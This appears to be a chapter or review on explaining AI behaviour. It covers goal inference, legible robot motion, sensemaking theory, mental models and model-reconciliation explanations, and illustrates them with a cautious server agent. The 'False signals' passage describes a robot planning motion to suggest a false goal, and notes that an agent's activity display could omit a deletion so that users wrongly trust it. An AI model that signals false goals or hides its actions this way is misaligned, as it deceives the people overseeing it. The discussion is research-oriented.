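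| Measures the size of each folder | .80 | .80 | .50 |
| Checks which files the running jobs are using | .60 | .05 | .92 |

Measuring the folders is equally likely under both goals, so it leaves the odds unchanged. Checking the jobs is 12 times as likely under caution as under speed. A user who initially thought the two goals equally likely would now put the probability of caution at .60 / (.60 + .05), or about .92. A user who initially thought speed nine times as likely as caution would reach only .57 after the same check.

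Baker and colleagues calculate the probability of an action given a goal by assuming that every step carries a penalty until the actor reaches the goal. The actor usually takes the route with the lowest total penalty, and a parameter, β, sets how strictly. When β is high, a single detour is strong evidence against a goal, but when β is low, it could just be a careless step.

They tested this on short animations of "aliens" moving through mazes towards one of three marked goals, A, B or C. In one experiment, 16 people rated the goals at various points along the way. In another, 16 people saw a longer path first and then judged which goal the alien had had in mind at an earlier point. The researchers compared these ratings with four models:

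| Model of how people infer the goal | Correlation with ratings made along the way | Correlation with ratings made looking back |
|---|---|---|
| The goal never changes | .82 | .57 |
| The goal never changes, but the alien may stop somewhere first | .93 | .58 |
| The goal can change | .97 | .95 |
| The goal is whatever the alien last moved towards | .96 | .91 |

The model in which goals can change did best, but the model based on the latest move did almost as well. Since the latter involves no inverse planning over the whole path, the high correlations alone are not strong evidence that people reason in this way. The cases where the two models disagreed are better evidence. In some mazes, the alien walked around a wall that had a gap in it, then reached a point where its latest moves fitted A and B equally well. People rated A nearly twice as likely as B, because an alien heading for B would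 have gone through the gap. The model based on the latest move rated A and B almost equally.

### Legible and predictable motion

A robot can use the same calculation to choose movements that will lead an observer to the right goal. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish two properties that are easy to confuse:

- Legible motion lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.
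- Predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

The distinction follows one in Csibra and Gergely's *'Obsessed with goals'* between inferring a goal from an action and inferring an action from a goal.

Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Generating Legible Motion*, give the formulas. Let C be the cost of a path, and let V_G(x) be the lowest possible cost of getting from point x to goal G. A robot has started at S and reached Q. The observer's estimate of its goal is:

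P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−C(path so far) − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

This compares the cost of reaching G by way of the path so far with the cost of going there directly. The less the robot has gone out of its way for G, the more likely G becomes. If G* is the robot's real goal, the two scores are:

Predictability = exp(−C(whole path))

Legibility = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

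Legibility is therefore the average probability that the observer assigns to the real goal during the movement. The function f(t), which can be the time remaining, for example, gives early moments more weight.

The two scores can conflict when a robot reaches for one of two cups that stand close together. Suppose the cups are 4 units apart, each is 10 units from the robot's hand, and the cost of a path is its length. The robot wants the right-hand cup, and the observer initially thinks either cup equally likely. After the hand has moved 2 units, the results are:

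| First movement | Probability given to the right-hand cup | Length of the whole path |
|---|---|---|
| Straight towards the cup | .55 | 10.0 |
| 45 degrees to the right, then straight to the cup | .66 | 10.4 |

The direct path to the right-hand cup is the most predictable, but at first it looks much like the path to the left-hand cup. Swinging out to the right makes the goal clearer because it would be an inefficient way to reach the left-hand cup. However, the extra distance lowers the predictability score by about a third. The exact probabilities depend on β and the unit of length, which both affect how strictly the observer expects the robot to be efficient.

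### Tests with observers and partners

A program that only maximises legibility can exaggerate a movement without limit. In this example, the robot's legibility score keeps rising as it swings further to the right, long after a person would start to wonder what it was doing. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limited how inefficient the path could be and tested how high to set that limit.

In one experiment, people watched a 28-second video of a dot moving towards one of two goals and stopped the video once they felt sure which goal the dot was heading for. Correct answers scored more the earlier they came, and wrong answers scored nothing. The seven versions of the video ranged from a direct path to a very exaggerated one with a cost limit of 320. Across 297 usable responses, moderate exaggeration helped, and the average score was highest at a limit of 40. Higher limits did not improve the score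 further, but they did not significantly lower it either.

The most exaggerated path had a problem that the scores didn't reveal. People either guessed at the start or waited until the end, so the researchers ran a second study in which 90 people saw exactly half of each video. Those who saw the moderate path were more confident of the right goal than those who saw the most exaggerated one. The paper reports this difference as significant but gives a p-value of 0.45, presumably a misprint for 0.045. People who saw the exaggerated path were also more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither goal.

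In *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration* (2015), Dragan, Bauman and colleagues had 18 people prepare tea orders with a two-armed robot, a harder task than watching a dot. The robot fetched one of four coloured cups, and the person collected ingredients from bins of the same colour. The sooner people recognised which cup the robot was reaching for, the sooner they could start. Each person worked with three kinds of motion: legible and predictable motion, as defined above, and "functional" motion, which only had to reach the cup without hitting anything.

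Legible motion led to better coordination than predictable motion, and predictable motion was better than functional motion. The comparison with functional motion probably overstates the benefits of legibility and predictability, because the researchers deliberately chose functional paths that were hard to read. The comparison between legible and predictable motion is fairer, though it involved only 18 people. In later comparisons, simple straight movements sometimes showed a robot's goal as well as exaggerated ones did, depending on how human-like the robot was.

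The participants also described the legible motion as closer to what they had expected, although it was designed to be less predictable. This effect disappeared in a follow-up study where participants didn't have to infer the robot's goal. People who found a movement useful seem to have decided afterwards that it was normal. By contrast, some participants thought the robot was searching for something or trying to deceive them when it used the functional motion, though it was doing neither.

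### An explanation without words

Legible behaviour is an implicit explanation. It lets observers infer what an agent is trying to do while they still have time to respond. In Lombrozo's terms, observers go through the process of explaining without receiving the product, a stated explanation.

Legible movement is also contrastive, because the legibility score compares the real goal only with other goals on a list. When the robot reaches for the right-hand cup, the left-hand cup is the foil. The movement may not rule out a goal that the observer has in mind but the list omits. A partner who thinks the robot might be about to wipe the table will learn little from a path designed to distinguish between two cups.

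Sometimes an observer can also infer a constraint, as the infants did when they expected an obstacle behind the screen. A user who sees the server agent check the temporary files and leave them alone may realise that something is using them. But exaggeration can lead an observer to infer a constraint that doesn't exist. A partner who assumes the robot always takes the most efficient path could conclude from its swing to the right that something was blocking the way.

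Legible behaviour shows an actor's goal but not why the actor has it. The robot's partner can see which cup the robot is reaching for, but not whether a customer ordered it or the robot misread the order. The check for running jobs suggests that the agent is trying to avoid disrupting work, but doesn't show whether the user's instructions, a company rule or a habit from training led it to do so. Answering these questions requires a reason explanation or an account of where the reasons came from.

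### What can go wrong

**Efficiency.** The robot's detour made its path 4 per cent longer. A software agent can sometimes become more legible without adding steps, by reordering them. Suppose it has to take ten steps before it changes any files. Nine are equally likely whether it values caution or speed, and the other is the check for running jobs. If the first step has a weight of 10, the second 9 and so on, the legibility score is about .92 with the check first and .51 with the check last. This works only if the steps can come in any order.

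**Wrong assumptions.** An observer judges efficiency by the constraints they know about. Suppose the colleague who owns the old backups sees the agent moving them, and thinks at first that it is equally likely to be freeing up space or closing down her project. If she knows that the temporary files are in use, she might give the move a probability of .50 under either goal, and she would learn nothing from it about which goal the agent has. But if she thinks those files are idle, she will expect an agent that needs space to delete them first. If this lowers the probability of the move to .05 for an agent freeing up space, she will think it about 91 per cent likely that the agent is closing down her project.

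Baker and colleagues avoided this problem by making the walls and goals visible and assuming the aliens knew the whole maze. They described how the model could handle actors with false or incomplete beliefs, but did not test this. An agent on a busy server often knows things its users do not, and vice versa.

**False signals.** An actor can use the same methods to suggest a goal it does not have. If a program replaces the real goal in the legibility formula with the left-hand cup, it will find a path that makes people expect the robot to take that cup. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) extended the method to deception in this way. An observer may not notice the deception even after it ends. In the maze experiments, people quickly accepted a new goal when the alien turned towards it, and the best model represented this as a change of mind. Someone who sees the robot turn to the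 right-hand cup at the last moment may also assume that it changed its mind.

People can watch a robot's arm move, but they can see a software agent's actions only if a program displays them. An activity log can do this, but other users may not understand a command that shows an administrator exactly what the agent is checking. The agent could add a caption such as "checking whether any job is using these files". Users would then rely on the agent's words as well as its behaviour, so the caption would have to be faithful.

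Whoever decides what to display also influences what the user infers. If the display shows that the agent checked for running jobs but leaves out that it then deleted the files anyway, the user may wrongly be 92 per cent sure that the agent is cautious.

Users may also lack clear expectations about how an agent should work. Most people roughly know the easiest way to reach for a cup, and the legibility formula depends on such expectations to measure a path's efficiency. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that this measure is hard to find even for robots. They suggest that a robot could learn what a particular user expects, or could teach the user what to expect. A person who has never managed a server may not know which command is efficient, so they may learn very little about the agent's goal from watching it run an efficient sequence of commands.

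## Sensemaking: fitting observations and frames to each other

An administrator who watches the server agent's commands might recognise a careful clean-up, while other users may have no structure to fit the commands into. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues call such a structure a frame. It can be a story about what happened, a map of where things are, a script for who does what, or a plan of action. Data are the observations that a person picks out and interprets using a frame. Sensemaking is fitting data into a frame and a frame around the data, and it usually starts with a surprise.

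### From Weick to the data-frame theory

The term comes mainly from the organisational researcher Karl Weick, who wrote in 1995 about how people in organisations find meaning in events that don't match their expectations. Weick held that people look for an account plausible enough to let them get on with their work, even if it isn't accurate. He paid particular attention to how colleagues and roles shape that account.

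Klein's group wanted to know what happens in one person's mind. The US Army paid for the research because its officers often have to understand unfamiliar situations quickly. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007) describes the project, which ran from 2001 to 2004 and produced the data-frame theory.

The theory describes a circular process in which observations suggest a frame, and the frame determines which observations a person notices and how they interpret them. An incident from the project shows how this can go wrong. In 2002, American peacekeepers in Kosovo were escorting a bus that took students from the Serb minority to college. To save money, they cut the escort from two armoured vehicles to one and then to none, and the number of riders fell from at least 60 a day to about 10.

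The students' mothers were keeping them at home, but the peacekeepers assumed that the students decided for themselves whether to ride. So they aimed their reassurance at the students, with drone video of the route and posters promising security. They took a long time to discover the mothers' role because, in their frame, the parents' opinions did not count as data.

According to Sieck and colleagues, one or two key observations, which they call anchors, bring the first frame to mind. The frame also creates expectations, and when events don't meet them, a person has a reason to question the frame. The peacekeepers could tell from the fall in riders that something was wrong, but their frame gave them no reason to ask the mothers.

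### Six things people do with a frame

The theory distinguishes six activities, which people can do in any order. The user of the shared server might go through them as follows.

The user sees that the disk has room again and assumes that the agent deleted the temporary files. This assumption is the frame, and the free space is its anchor. Elaborating a frame means adding detail to it by looking for more data or inferring them. The user infers from the amount of free space that the agent deleted nearly all the temporary files.

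People start to question a frame when some data don't fit it. The user notices that an old project's backups are gone and the temporary folder is still full.

Preserving a frame means keeping it despite such data. This can be sensible, since an odd observation may be false or unimportant. But people also preserve wrong frames by explaining away good data. The user reasons that a job must have written new temporary files since the clean-up, and that the colleague who owns the old project must have removed the backups herself. Both guesses are reasonable, so it is easy to keep the wrong frame. This can lead to further mistakes. When the disk fills up again, the user may tell the agent to do the same as last time, expecting it to delete temporary files.

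Suppose the colleague then says that she never touched the backups. The user now has two frames, that the agent deleted the backups or that it moved them, and compares them by looking for evidence that fits only one. The user checks the cheaper storage, which should contain the backups only if the agent moved them, and finds them there.

The user still can't see why the agent would move backups and leave temporary files alone, so they have to seek a new frame. They do this by finding new anchors and building on what they know about causes. The user lists the running jobs, sees that one is using the temporary files, and knows that deleting a file can crash a job that needs it.

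Finally, the user replaces the old frame, which the researchers call reframing. In the new frame, the agent frees space without interrupting anyone's work. The full temporary folder, which the user had explained away, now makes sense. The user's goal changes too. They had meant to restore the backups but now decide to leave them where they are.

### What the Army project found

The project started with the Framework for Observing, Comprehending, and Understanding Situations, from which the report takes its title. The researchers dropped this model in the first year because it left out important parts of the process. They replaced it with a first version of the data-frame theory, which had four activities. After reviewing incidents involving fire commanders, nurses caring for newborns, naval teams and infantry leaders, they expanded the list to six.

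In the first experiment, six experts and six novices read short reports about events in Bosnia, one at a time, and said what they thought was going on. All 12 were Army specialists in information operations, which roughly means influencing what people in an area know and believe. In one scenario, an unsolved sewage problem in a refugee camp led to a cholera outbreak, which spread when refugees moved to another camp. The researchers mixed in reports unrelated to the main events.

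Both groups looked for connections between the messages, even the irrelevant ones, and used the same strategies. The experts found more connections and were more likely to question the quality of a report. The novices were more likely to dismiss important messages as noise. Sieck and colleagues concluded that novices would gain little from being taught to think like experts, since they were already trying to make the right connections and mainly lacked knowledge.

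This conclusion depends on very few people and on comments that two coders sorted by hand. In a second analysis, with five experts and six novices, the two groups spent similar shares of their sensemaking comments on elaborating a frame (64 and 61 per cent), questioning it (32 and 37 per cent) and comparing frames (5 and 2 per cent). A test with 11 people could easily miss a real difference. The researchers could not separate all six activities in these comments, so the analysis provides no figures for preserving, seeking or replacing a frame. Experts worked out what was happening before proposing any action, while novices mixed the two. The researchers describe this difference as striking, but it was not statistically significant (p = .10).

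The researchers also concluded that people cannot form a complete internal account, or mental model, of how something as complex and open as a peacekeeping mission works. Even experts rely on fragments, such as local links between cause and effect, rules of thumb and familiar patterns, which they assemble when a situation requires it. The server's user drew on one such fragment, the knowledge that deleting a file can crash a job. The researchers' conclusion is a plausible reading of the interviews and incidents, but the project did not test it separately.

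The last two experiments were larger. They involved 20 laypeople, 23 novices who had almost finished their training, and 17 people with field experience, four of whom their peers had named as experts. All 60 read an account of the Kosovo bus incident that left out the ending, then described how they understood it and what else they would want to know. Two questions would have helped them find the real cause:

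| Group | Number of people | Asked why the students had stopped riding | Asked whether someone else was influencing the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Trained novices | 23 | 1 | 2 |
| People with field experience | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Nominated experts | 4 | 2 | 2 |

People with field experience, including the experts, were about four times as likely as the others to ask each question, and these differences were significant. Neither question requires technical knowledge. But only three of the 60 participants guessed that the families were keeping the students at home, and experience made no difference. Participants were reading a fixed text, so they could not get answers to their questions. The experiment therefore shows that experienced people ask better questions about an anomaly, but not that their questions lead them to the correct explanation.

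An earlier experiment by the psychologist Kevin Dunbar, published in 1993, does suggest that such questions help. Participants started with a wrong hypothesis about how genes control other genes and ran simulated experiments. Those who set out to explain the results that didn't fit the hypothesis usually found the real mechanism, while those who kept trying to support it never did.

It is unclear whether experts are less likely to fixate on a wrong frame. The same 60 people read about an Afghan governor who had met with opponents of the United States. In the original incident, most of the Americans thought he was hostile, but he was trying to improve relations between local groups. People with field experience considered more explanations than trained novices (an average of 1.4 against 0.8), but not significantly more than laypeople (1.2). They also started out more confident than laypeople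 that they understood the situation, which doesn't suggest they were more open to other explanations. The coding was also less reliable here. Before discussing their differences, the two raters agreed in only 56 per cent of cases on whether a participant had suspended judgement.

### When a story is plausible enough

If people can always add more detail to a frame, they need a way to decide when to stop. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) propose that people stop when their story feels plausible. In this model, a surprised person builds a chain of events that leads to the surprise. At each link, they use their imagination to judge whether the causes they know about would be enough to produce the next event. If not, they feel the gap as mental strain, which they can reduce by gathering information, doubting the data, making an assumption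 or adding to the story. If maintaining the story takes too much effort, they lose faith in it and look for another.

To explain the missing backups, the server's user only had to assume that a colleague had removed them. If the backups of five projects had disappeared, the user would have had to assume that five colleagues had all removed backups on the same afternoon. The user would probably have doubted that less plausible explanation sooner.

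The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how plausible a wrong story can become. Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's speed, and the autopilot switched off. According to Klein and colleagues, the junior pilot at the controls kept climbing, apparently because he believed that the aircraft's computers made a stall impossible, though this protection no longer worked. A stall warning sounded, then stopped because the aircraft had become too slow for the system to give one. He probably took the silence as a good sign. When his more experienced colleague correctly lowered the nose, the aircraft sped up and the warning returned, which within the pilots' frame seemed to mean that things were getting worse.

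This reconstruction is uncertain, and other accounts emphasise the pilot's training. The evidence for the model as a whole is also thin, because it comes from a method that is reasonable for forming a hypothesis but can't confirm one. Klein chose 23 cases from an earlier collection of 73, partly because they were more detailed, and reviewed them alone by imagining himself as the person trying to understand.

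The model does describe a real danger, because a story that is easy to imagine may still be false. In 1988, the captain of the American warship USS Vincennes had to decide whether an approaching aircraft was an airliner or a military plane about to attack. Each story conflicted with some of the data. In Klein's analysis, the captain rejected the airliner story because its inconsistencies were harder to explain away. The aircraft was an Iranian airliner, and the ship shot it down.

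### From a surprise to a hypothesis

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described a similar process in the nineteenth century and called it abduction, which means reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020), in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process*, divide Peirce's account into five steps:

1. A person observes something surprising or interesting.
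2. They think of one or more possible explanations.
3. They judge how plausible each explanation is.
4. They usually come to prefer one.
5. They keep it provisionally and look for further observations that could support or contradict it.

Deduction applies a general rule to a case, and induction generalises from several cases. Abduction also requires the person to contribute ideas, since an empty backup folder does not imply that a job is running elsewhere on the server.

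Other philosophers have stated abduction more formally. If hypothesis H would, if true, explain a set of facts D, and no other hypothesis explains D as well, then H is probably true. In practice, "no other hypothesis" means none that the person has thought of, so the peacekeepers could have followed this pattern perfectly and still overlooked the mothers.

Hoffman and colleagues find that Peirce's steps closely match the data-frame theory, with one main difference. Peirce's account runs roughly in a line from observation to explanation, while the data-frame theory describes a loop. The formal pattern treats D as given, but in the data-frame theory a person's current frame has already affected what D contains. The server's user had seen the full temporary folder but dismissed it because they thought a later job had filled it. Someone can therefore reason well from the facts they selected and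 still reach the wrong conclusion.

### Could the theory be wrong?

Treated as a list of activities, the theory rules out almost nothing. For example, people who are surprised have replaced their frame if they change their minds and preserved it if they don't.

Most of the evidence so far also comes from people who helped develop the theory. Pontis and Blandford (2015), in *Understanding “Influence”*, tested it independently on a different kind of task. They asked 11 academics to name three influential researchers and three likely future leaders, first in the academics' own field, human–computer interaction, and then in chemistry. They coded 16 of the 44 completed tasks in depth, all from four participants.

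No participant replaced a frame. Participants first decided what "influential" meant, such as having many citations or prizes, and then searched for people who matched. This conflicts with the claim that neither the frame nor the data comes first. But the task may explain both results. Pontis and Blandford told participants that there were no right or wrong answers, so little that participants found could prove a frame wrong. Pontis and Blandford kept the theory and added activities to it, including making a decision. If researchers can always add activities when the results don't fit, the theory will be very hard to refute.

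Some predictions in the Army project did fail. The researchers expected experts to be less confident than novices in confusing situations and to follow more of the separate storylines in the reports. The experts were, if anything, more confident, and did not follow more storylines. But these predictions were about expertise, and the theory itself was compatible with either result.

Experiments could disprove some of the theory's more specific claims. If the first observations anchor a frame, and the frame determines what people notice later, the order of the observations should matter. Researchers could give two groups of users the same facts about the server agent's work, starting with the free disk space for one group and the running job for the other. If both groups then noticed and remembered the same things, that would cast serious doubt on the theory's central claim.

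Klein and colleagues suggest three tests of the plausibility model. They predict that people will stop looking for an explanation abruptly, once the story makes sense, and that people notice gaps between the events of a story more readily than improbable or illogical claims. Either prediction could turn out to be wrong. Their third prediction, that curiosity and tolerance for uncertainty affect how people judge plausibility, is a less useful test because many theories would predict the same.

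*The Question of Questioning* (Lehman, 2024) reports seven studies of how people come to question a frame. Some tested three strategies that encourage people to consider how a situation could have been different, and Lehman then applied one of them to academic hiring.

### What a user needs to question a frame

If the theory is right, an agent cannot simply transfer its own understanding to a user. Sieck and colleagues make this point about software for intelligence analysts. Such software can change the data that analysts work with, but they still interpret the results through their own frames. Users interpret an agent's explanations in the same way. If the agent says, "I left the running job's files alone," a user who believes that it deleted temporary files may conclude that it deleted all the others.

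A ready-made answer can also strengthen a wrong frame. If the agent says only that the disk was nearly full and that it freed some space, a user who already believes it deleted the temporary files has no reason to doubt that. The computer scientist Roger Schank argued in 1986 that being told an answer is often a waste of time, because people learn from the questions that come up as they work out an explanation themselves.

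Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, reach a similar conclusion from Weick's work, but focus less on the steps of one person's reasoning than on the circumstances around it. Weick listed seven properties of sensemaking: it depends on people's identity and social setting, looks back on experience, responds to surroundings that people have partly created, is ongoing, builds on a few selected cues, and favours plausibility over accuracy. Kaur and colleagues derive a claim about machine-learning tools from each property. For example, they suggest that people given several explanations will adopt the one that best supports their view of themselves.

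Their claim about looking back is that explanations impair sensemaking if they arrive before people have had a chance to think about the model and its prediction. In their example, a radiologist uses a program that detects COVID-19 in chest X-rays and highlights the regions it relied on. These include marks that show how the X-ray was taken and have nothing to do with the lungs. A radiologist who first considered what the program should rely on might notice the problem, but one who sees the highlighted regions immediately may just make up a story that fits them.

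Kaur and colleagues illustrate these claims with examples but do not test them. Experiments by Buçinca and colleagues and by He and colleagues give some reason for doubt. In both, people who had first decided for themselves still often followed wrong advice. But they had not necessarily thought about how the system might have gone wrong, so neither experiment is a direct test.

Withholding an answer also creates work for the user. If the agent had said straight away that it had moved the backups because a job was using the temporary files, the user would not have needed to question a colleague and search the cheaper storage. A true answer that addresses the user's foil can replace a wrong frame in one sentence. Answers are dangerous when they are false or vague, or when they fit the wrong frame as well as the right one.

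To detect such answers, people need information that helps them question their frame, such as observations that don't fit, the options the agent rejected, and the source of each claim. Klein and colleagues recommend that systems flag discrepancies and highlight gaps in plausibility. The bus experiment suggests this may not be enough. Nearly three quarters of the participants recognised the fall in riders as the main problem, but only eight of the 60 asked why it had happened. Similarly, an agent that tells the user the temporary folder is still full may also have to give them a reason to ask why.

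## Mental models of AI systems and how they are repaired

A user who has worked out what the server agent did this afternoon may still not be able to predict what it will do tomorrow. To do that, they need a mental model, which is a person's internal account of how a system works. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird argued in a 1983 book that people reason by building mental models whose parts correspond to parts of the situation, then checking what follows. The psychologist Donald Norman applied the idea to people using machines in *Some Observations on Mental Models*, published the same year. He held that a mental model should let a person understand and anticipate what a system does, so the person must be able to "run" the model in their head.

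A frame organises what a person is observing now, for example that the agent moved the backups this afternoon. A mental model covers how a system behaves in general, for example that the agent leaves a file alone if a job is using it. People use their mental models to build frames, but they can correct a frame without changing the mental model.

Norman also distinguishes a user's mental model from a conceptual model, which a designer or teacher makes to represent the system accurately, consistently and completely. Designers rarely talk to users, so users have to infer how a system works from what they can see of it. Norman called this visible part the "system image", and the Interaction Design Foundation's *Mental models* describes it as open to interpretation, like a text. When a network has learned its behaviour, even its developers may have no accurate and complete conceptual model to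 pass on.

### What people's models are like

Norman made six observations about mental models after watching people use calculators, text editors, cameras and other devices. All six could apply to people who use an AI agent:

| Norman's observation | What it might look like with the server agent |
|---|---|
| Models are incomplete | The user knows that the agent can move files, but not how it chooses them |
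| People can "run" their models only to a limited extent | The user knows the agent's rules but can't work out what they imply for ten folders at once |
| Models are unstable, because people forget details | After a month away, the user no longer remembers that the agent checks for running jobs |
| Models have no firm boundaries | The user expects the agent to ask before moving files because another agent does |
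| Models are "unscientific" and include superstitions | The user ends every order with "be careful", without knowing whether it has any effect |
| People accept extra physical work to avoid mental work | The user copies every file beforehand instead of working out which ones are at risk |

The superstitions were clearest with calculators. Norman asked experienced users to solve arithmetic problems while thinking aloud. They all cleared the calculator before each problem, usually pressing the clear button several times, though only one of the three types of calculator needed clearing. But one person who had to clear the display in the middle of a problem hesitated for fear of losing stored numbers as well.

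Norman thinks this behaviour was fairly sensible. Pressing the button too often takes almost no effort, works on every calculator and saves the user from remembering which one needs it. The behaviour also shows what is missing from the user's model, since a superstitious user has found that an action seems to work but is unsure why.

These were observations of a few devices, not a controlled experiment, so they don't show how common each fault is. But other researchers have described mental models similarly. *Mental Models Concepts* quotes the systems scientist Jay Forrester, who wrote in 1971 that a mental model is fuzzy and incomplete and can change within a single conversation.

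### How researchers measure a mental model

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers have to infer it from what people say and do. Norman points out that the result is itself a model of a model. One person may also have several. A book from the US National Academies notes that a routine task may bring out a different model from the one the same person uses to recover from an error. Several methods are in use, each with its own weakness:

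| Method | What the server's user would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Say what the agent will do in a new case | A wrong model can give the right prediction |
| Drawing | Draw the steps by which the agent chooses files | Some people understand more than they can draw |
| Teaching back | Explain the agent to someone who has never used it | People may repeat phrases they don't understand |
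| Nearest explanation | Pick the description closest to their own view from a list | The list may suggest ideas they didn't have |

Prediction tasks can fail to distinguish different mental models if researchers choose the wrong cases. Suppose one user thinks the agent never deletes anything, while another thinks it deletes files that no job is using. Both will correctly predict that it leaves the temporary files alone while a job is running. To tell the two models apart with a prediction task, researchers have to ask about a time when no job is running. In their review, Mueller and colleagues therefore consider prediction tasks promising when combined with interviews, which can reveal the reasons behind an answer.

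Researchers can also ask people how a system goes wrong. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Veinott and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants had to give reasons why an AI system might fail. Gary Klein also came to think that a test of mental models should cover failures. He had defined a mental model as an understanding of how something works. According to ShadowBox Training's *Introducing the Mental Model Matrix*, a field study of eight people who run petrochemical plants from control panels led him and his colleagues to add how the system fails and how to work around its failures.

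### Explaining as repair

If people already have a model, however poor, explaining means changing that model. According to Klein's Cognitive Transformation Theory, an account of how people acquire mental skills, a teacher has to diagnose what is wrong with the learner's present model and may have to help the learner "unlearn" it, rather than add knowledge to a store.

*Modeling the Process by Which People Try to Explain Complex Things to Others* (Klein, Hoffman and colleagues, 2021) analysed 73 cases of explaining outside the laboratory, with particular interest in those about complex systems and technologies. In this account, an explainer has to consider what the learner knows and find out whether the learner is satisfied. The explainer therefore looks for errors and gaps in the learner's understanding and fixes them.

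The analysis produced separate models of local and global explaining. Local explaining starts when a device does something surprising. When a user asks why a server's backups are gone, for example, a good explainer works out which expectation failed. The user thought the temporary files were idle, so the explainer says that a running job was using them and checks whether what the device did now makes sense to the user.

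Global explanation does not have to start with a surprise. Someone about to use the server agent for the first time might learn its general rules, then hear about a time it moved some backups. In this case the explainer has less information about what to correct, because no failed expectation shows where the learner's model is wrong.

The study also found mistaken beliefs about how explaining happens and what helps people learn. Several of the same researchers later criticised two such ideas in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman, Jalaeian and colleagues, 2023). One is that local and global explanations are separate. The researchers point out that people who explain how a complex system works usually give examples, and that an explanation of one decision also gives hints about the system. The other idea, which they call "spoon feeding", is the assumption that a machine generates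 an explanation, the user receives and understands it, and performance improves. They object that this leaves out the user's own effort to make sense of the system.

There is some experimental evidence that local and global explanations have different effects. Mueller and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Lamia Alam of a simulated system for medical diagnosis. Justifications of single decisions made people more satisfied with those decisions at the time, while global explanations affected how well people thought they understood the system at the end. Explanations affected trust and satisfaction only at critical points, when the system was making errors or changing its diagnosis. This supports the idea that people need their mental models repaired mainly after a surprise. But people often overestimate their own understanding, so their judgement of it is a poor measure of their mental model.

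An experiment by the psychologist Williams suggests that explaining an anomaly may play a special role in changing beliefs. If so, an explainer could sometimes let users try to repair their own mental model of the AI system, though they may guess wrong.

### Repair as a calculation

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, turned a similar idea into a problem that a program can solve. They observe that a planning program usually explains its plan in terms of its own model, and they call this kind of explanation a soliloquy. It may not help a user whose model differs from the program's.

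In their approach, a model consists of the starting situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has a cost, conditions that must hold before it, and effects. The agent has a model M_A and a plan π that is the cheapest way to reach the goal according to M_A. The user has a different model, M_U, in which some other plan looks cheaper. An explanation is a set of changes to M_U, all consistent with M_A, that produces a new model M′. It is complete if

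C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

where C(π, M′) is the cost of the agent's plan in the new model and C*(M′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. In other words, the user would now choose the agent's plan too. The best explanation by this standard is the complete one with the fewest changes. To find it, a program can start from the user's model and try single changes, then combinations, until the agent's plan comes out cheapest. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) still defines explanation as an update that makes the agent's best plan the best one in the user's model as well.

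For the shared server, suppose that cost combines time and the risk of doing harm. The user and the agent agree that nobody should delete a file while a job is using it, but the user's model differs from the agent's in three respects. The user doesn't know that a job is using the temporary files, that moving backups includes a slow check of every copy, or that someone has already compressed the logs. The columns show the cost of each plan in the user's model as they learn these facts one by one:

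| Plan | At first | The temporary files are in use | Moving includes a slow check | The logs are already compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the temporary files | 1 | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |
| Move the backups | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Compress the logs | 5 | 5 | 5 | frees no space |
| Delete the backups | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Best plan | Delete the temporary files | Move the backups | Compress the logs | Move the backups |

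Knowing that the temporary files are in use is enough to make moving the backups the best plan in the user's eyes. Without that fact, neither of the others would have this effect, because deleting the temporary files would still have a cost of only 1.

The table also shows how a minimal repair can fail later. If the user learns about the slow check, compressing the logs will look better than the agent's plan. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning about the remaining differences between the models can't undo it. The shortest monotonic explanation here is that the temporary files are in use and the logs are already compressed. Given both facts, moving the backups is the best plan whether the user thinks it costs 3 or 7.

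One example is a robot that has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this can't see why the robot tucks in its arm. Telling them that driving requires a tucked arm is enough to explain the action. But if they then learn that driving also requires a lowered body, they will expect a separate action to lower it, because they don't know that tucking in the arm does so automatically. The monotonic explanation includes the facts that driving requires a lowered body and that tucking in the arm lowers it.

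To test the method, Chakraborti and colleagues deleted random parts of planning models and treated the damaged versions as the user's. In two of the three planning problems, the models differed in ten ways, and the shortest complete explanation needed between one and three changes. In the third, the models differed in five ways and the explanation needed four or five changes. How much an explanation can leave out therefore depends heavily on the problem. The search also slows as the number of differences grows. In one case it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. These tests measured the computation and did not involve people.

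The method relies on assumptions that rarely hold outside a laboratory. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the program knows the user's model, in the same formal language as its own, and that the user can work out the best plan from that model as well as the program can. The second assumption is doubtful, because Norman observed that people can barely "run" their models. A user might accept all the right facts and still not see that they favour moving the backups. Like Winikoff's method, this one also needs a model that a program can search, which a language-model agent may not have.

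The agent also assumes that its own model is correct. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) defends this as a starting point, because a robot that knew of an error would already have corrected it, but adds that an explanation may reveal an error. If the agent says the job is running and the user replies that it crashed this morning, the agent needs to repair its own model rather than the user's.

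### Whether better models help people

Experiments offer some evidence that teaching people how a system works helps them use it. In a 2012 study by Todd Kulesza and colleagues, 62 people used a music recommender over several days and could adjust its choices. Those who first had a short lesson on how it worked quickly formed sounder mental models. The people whose models improved most were significantly more likely to get the recommender to work to their satisfaction. This last result is a correlation, so it could be partly because people who enjoy adjusting a program learn more about it and also get more out of it.

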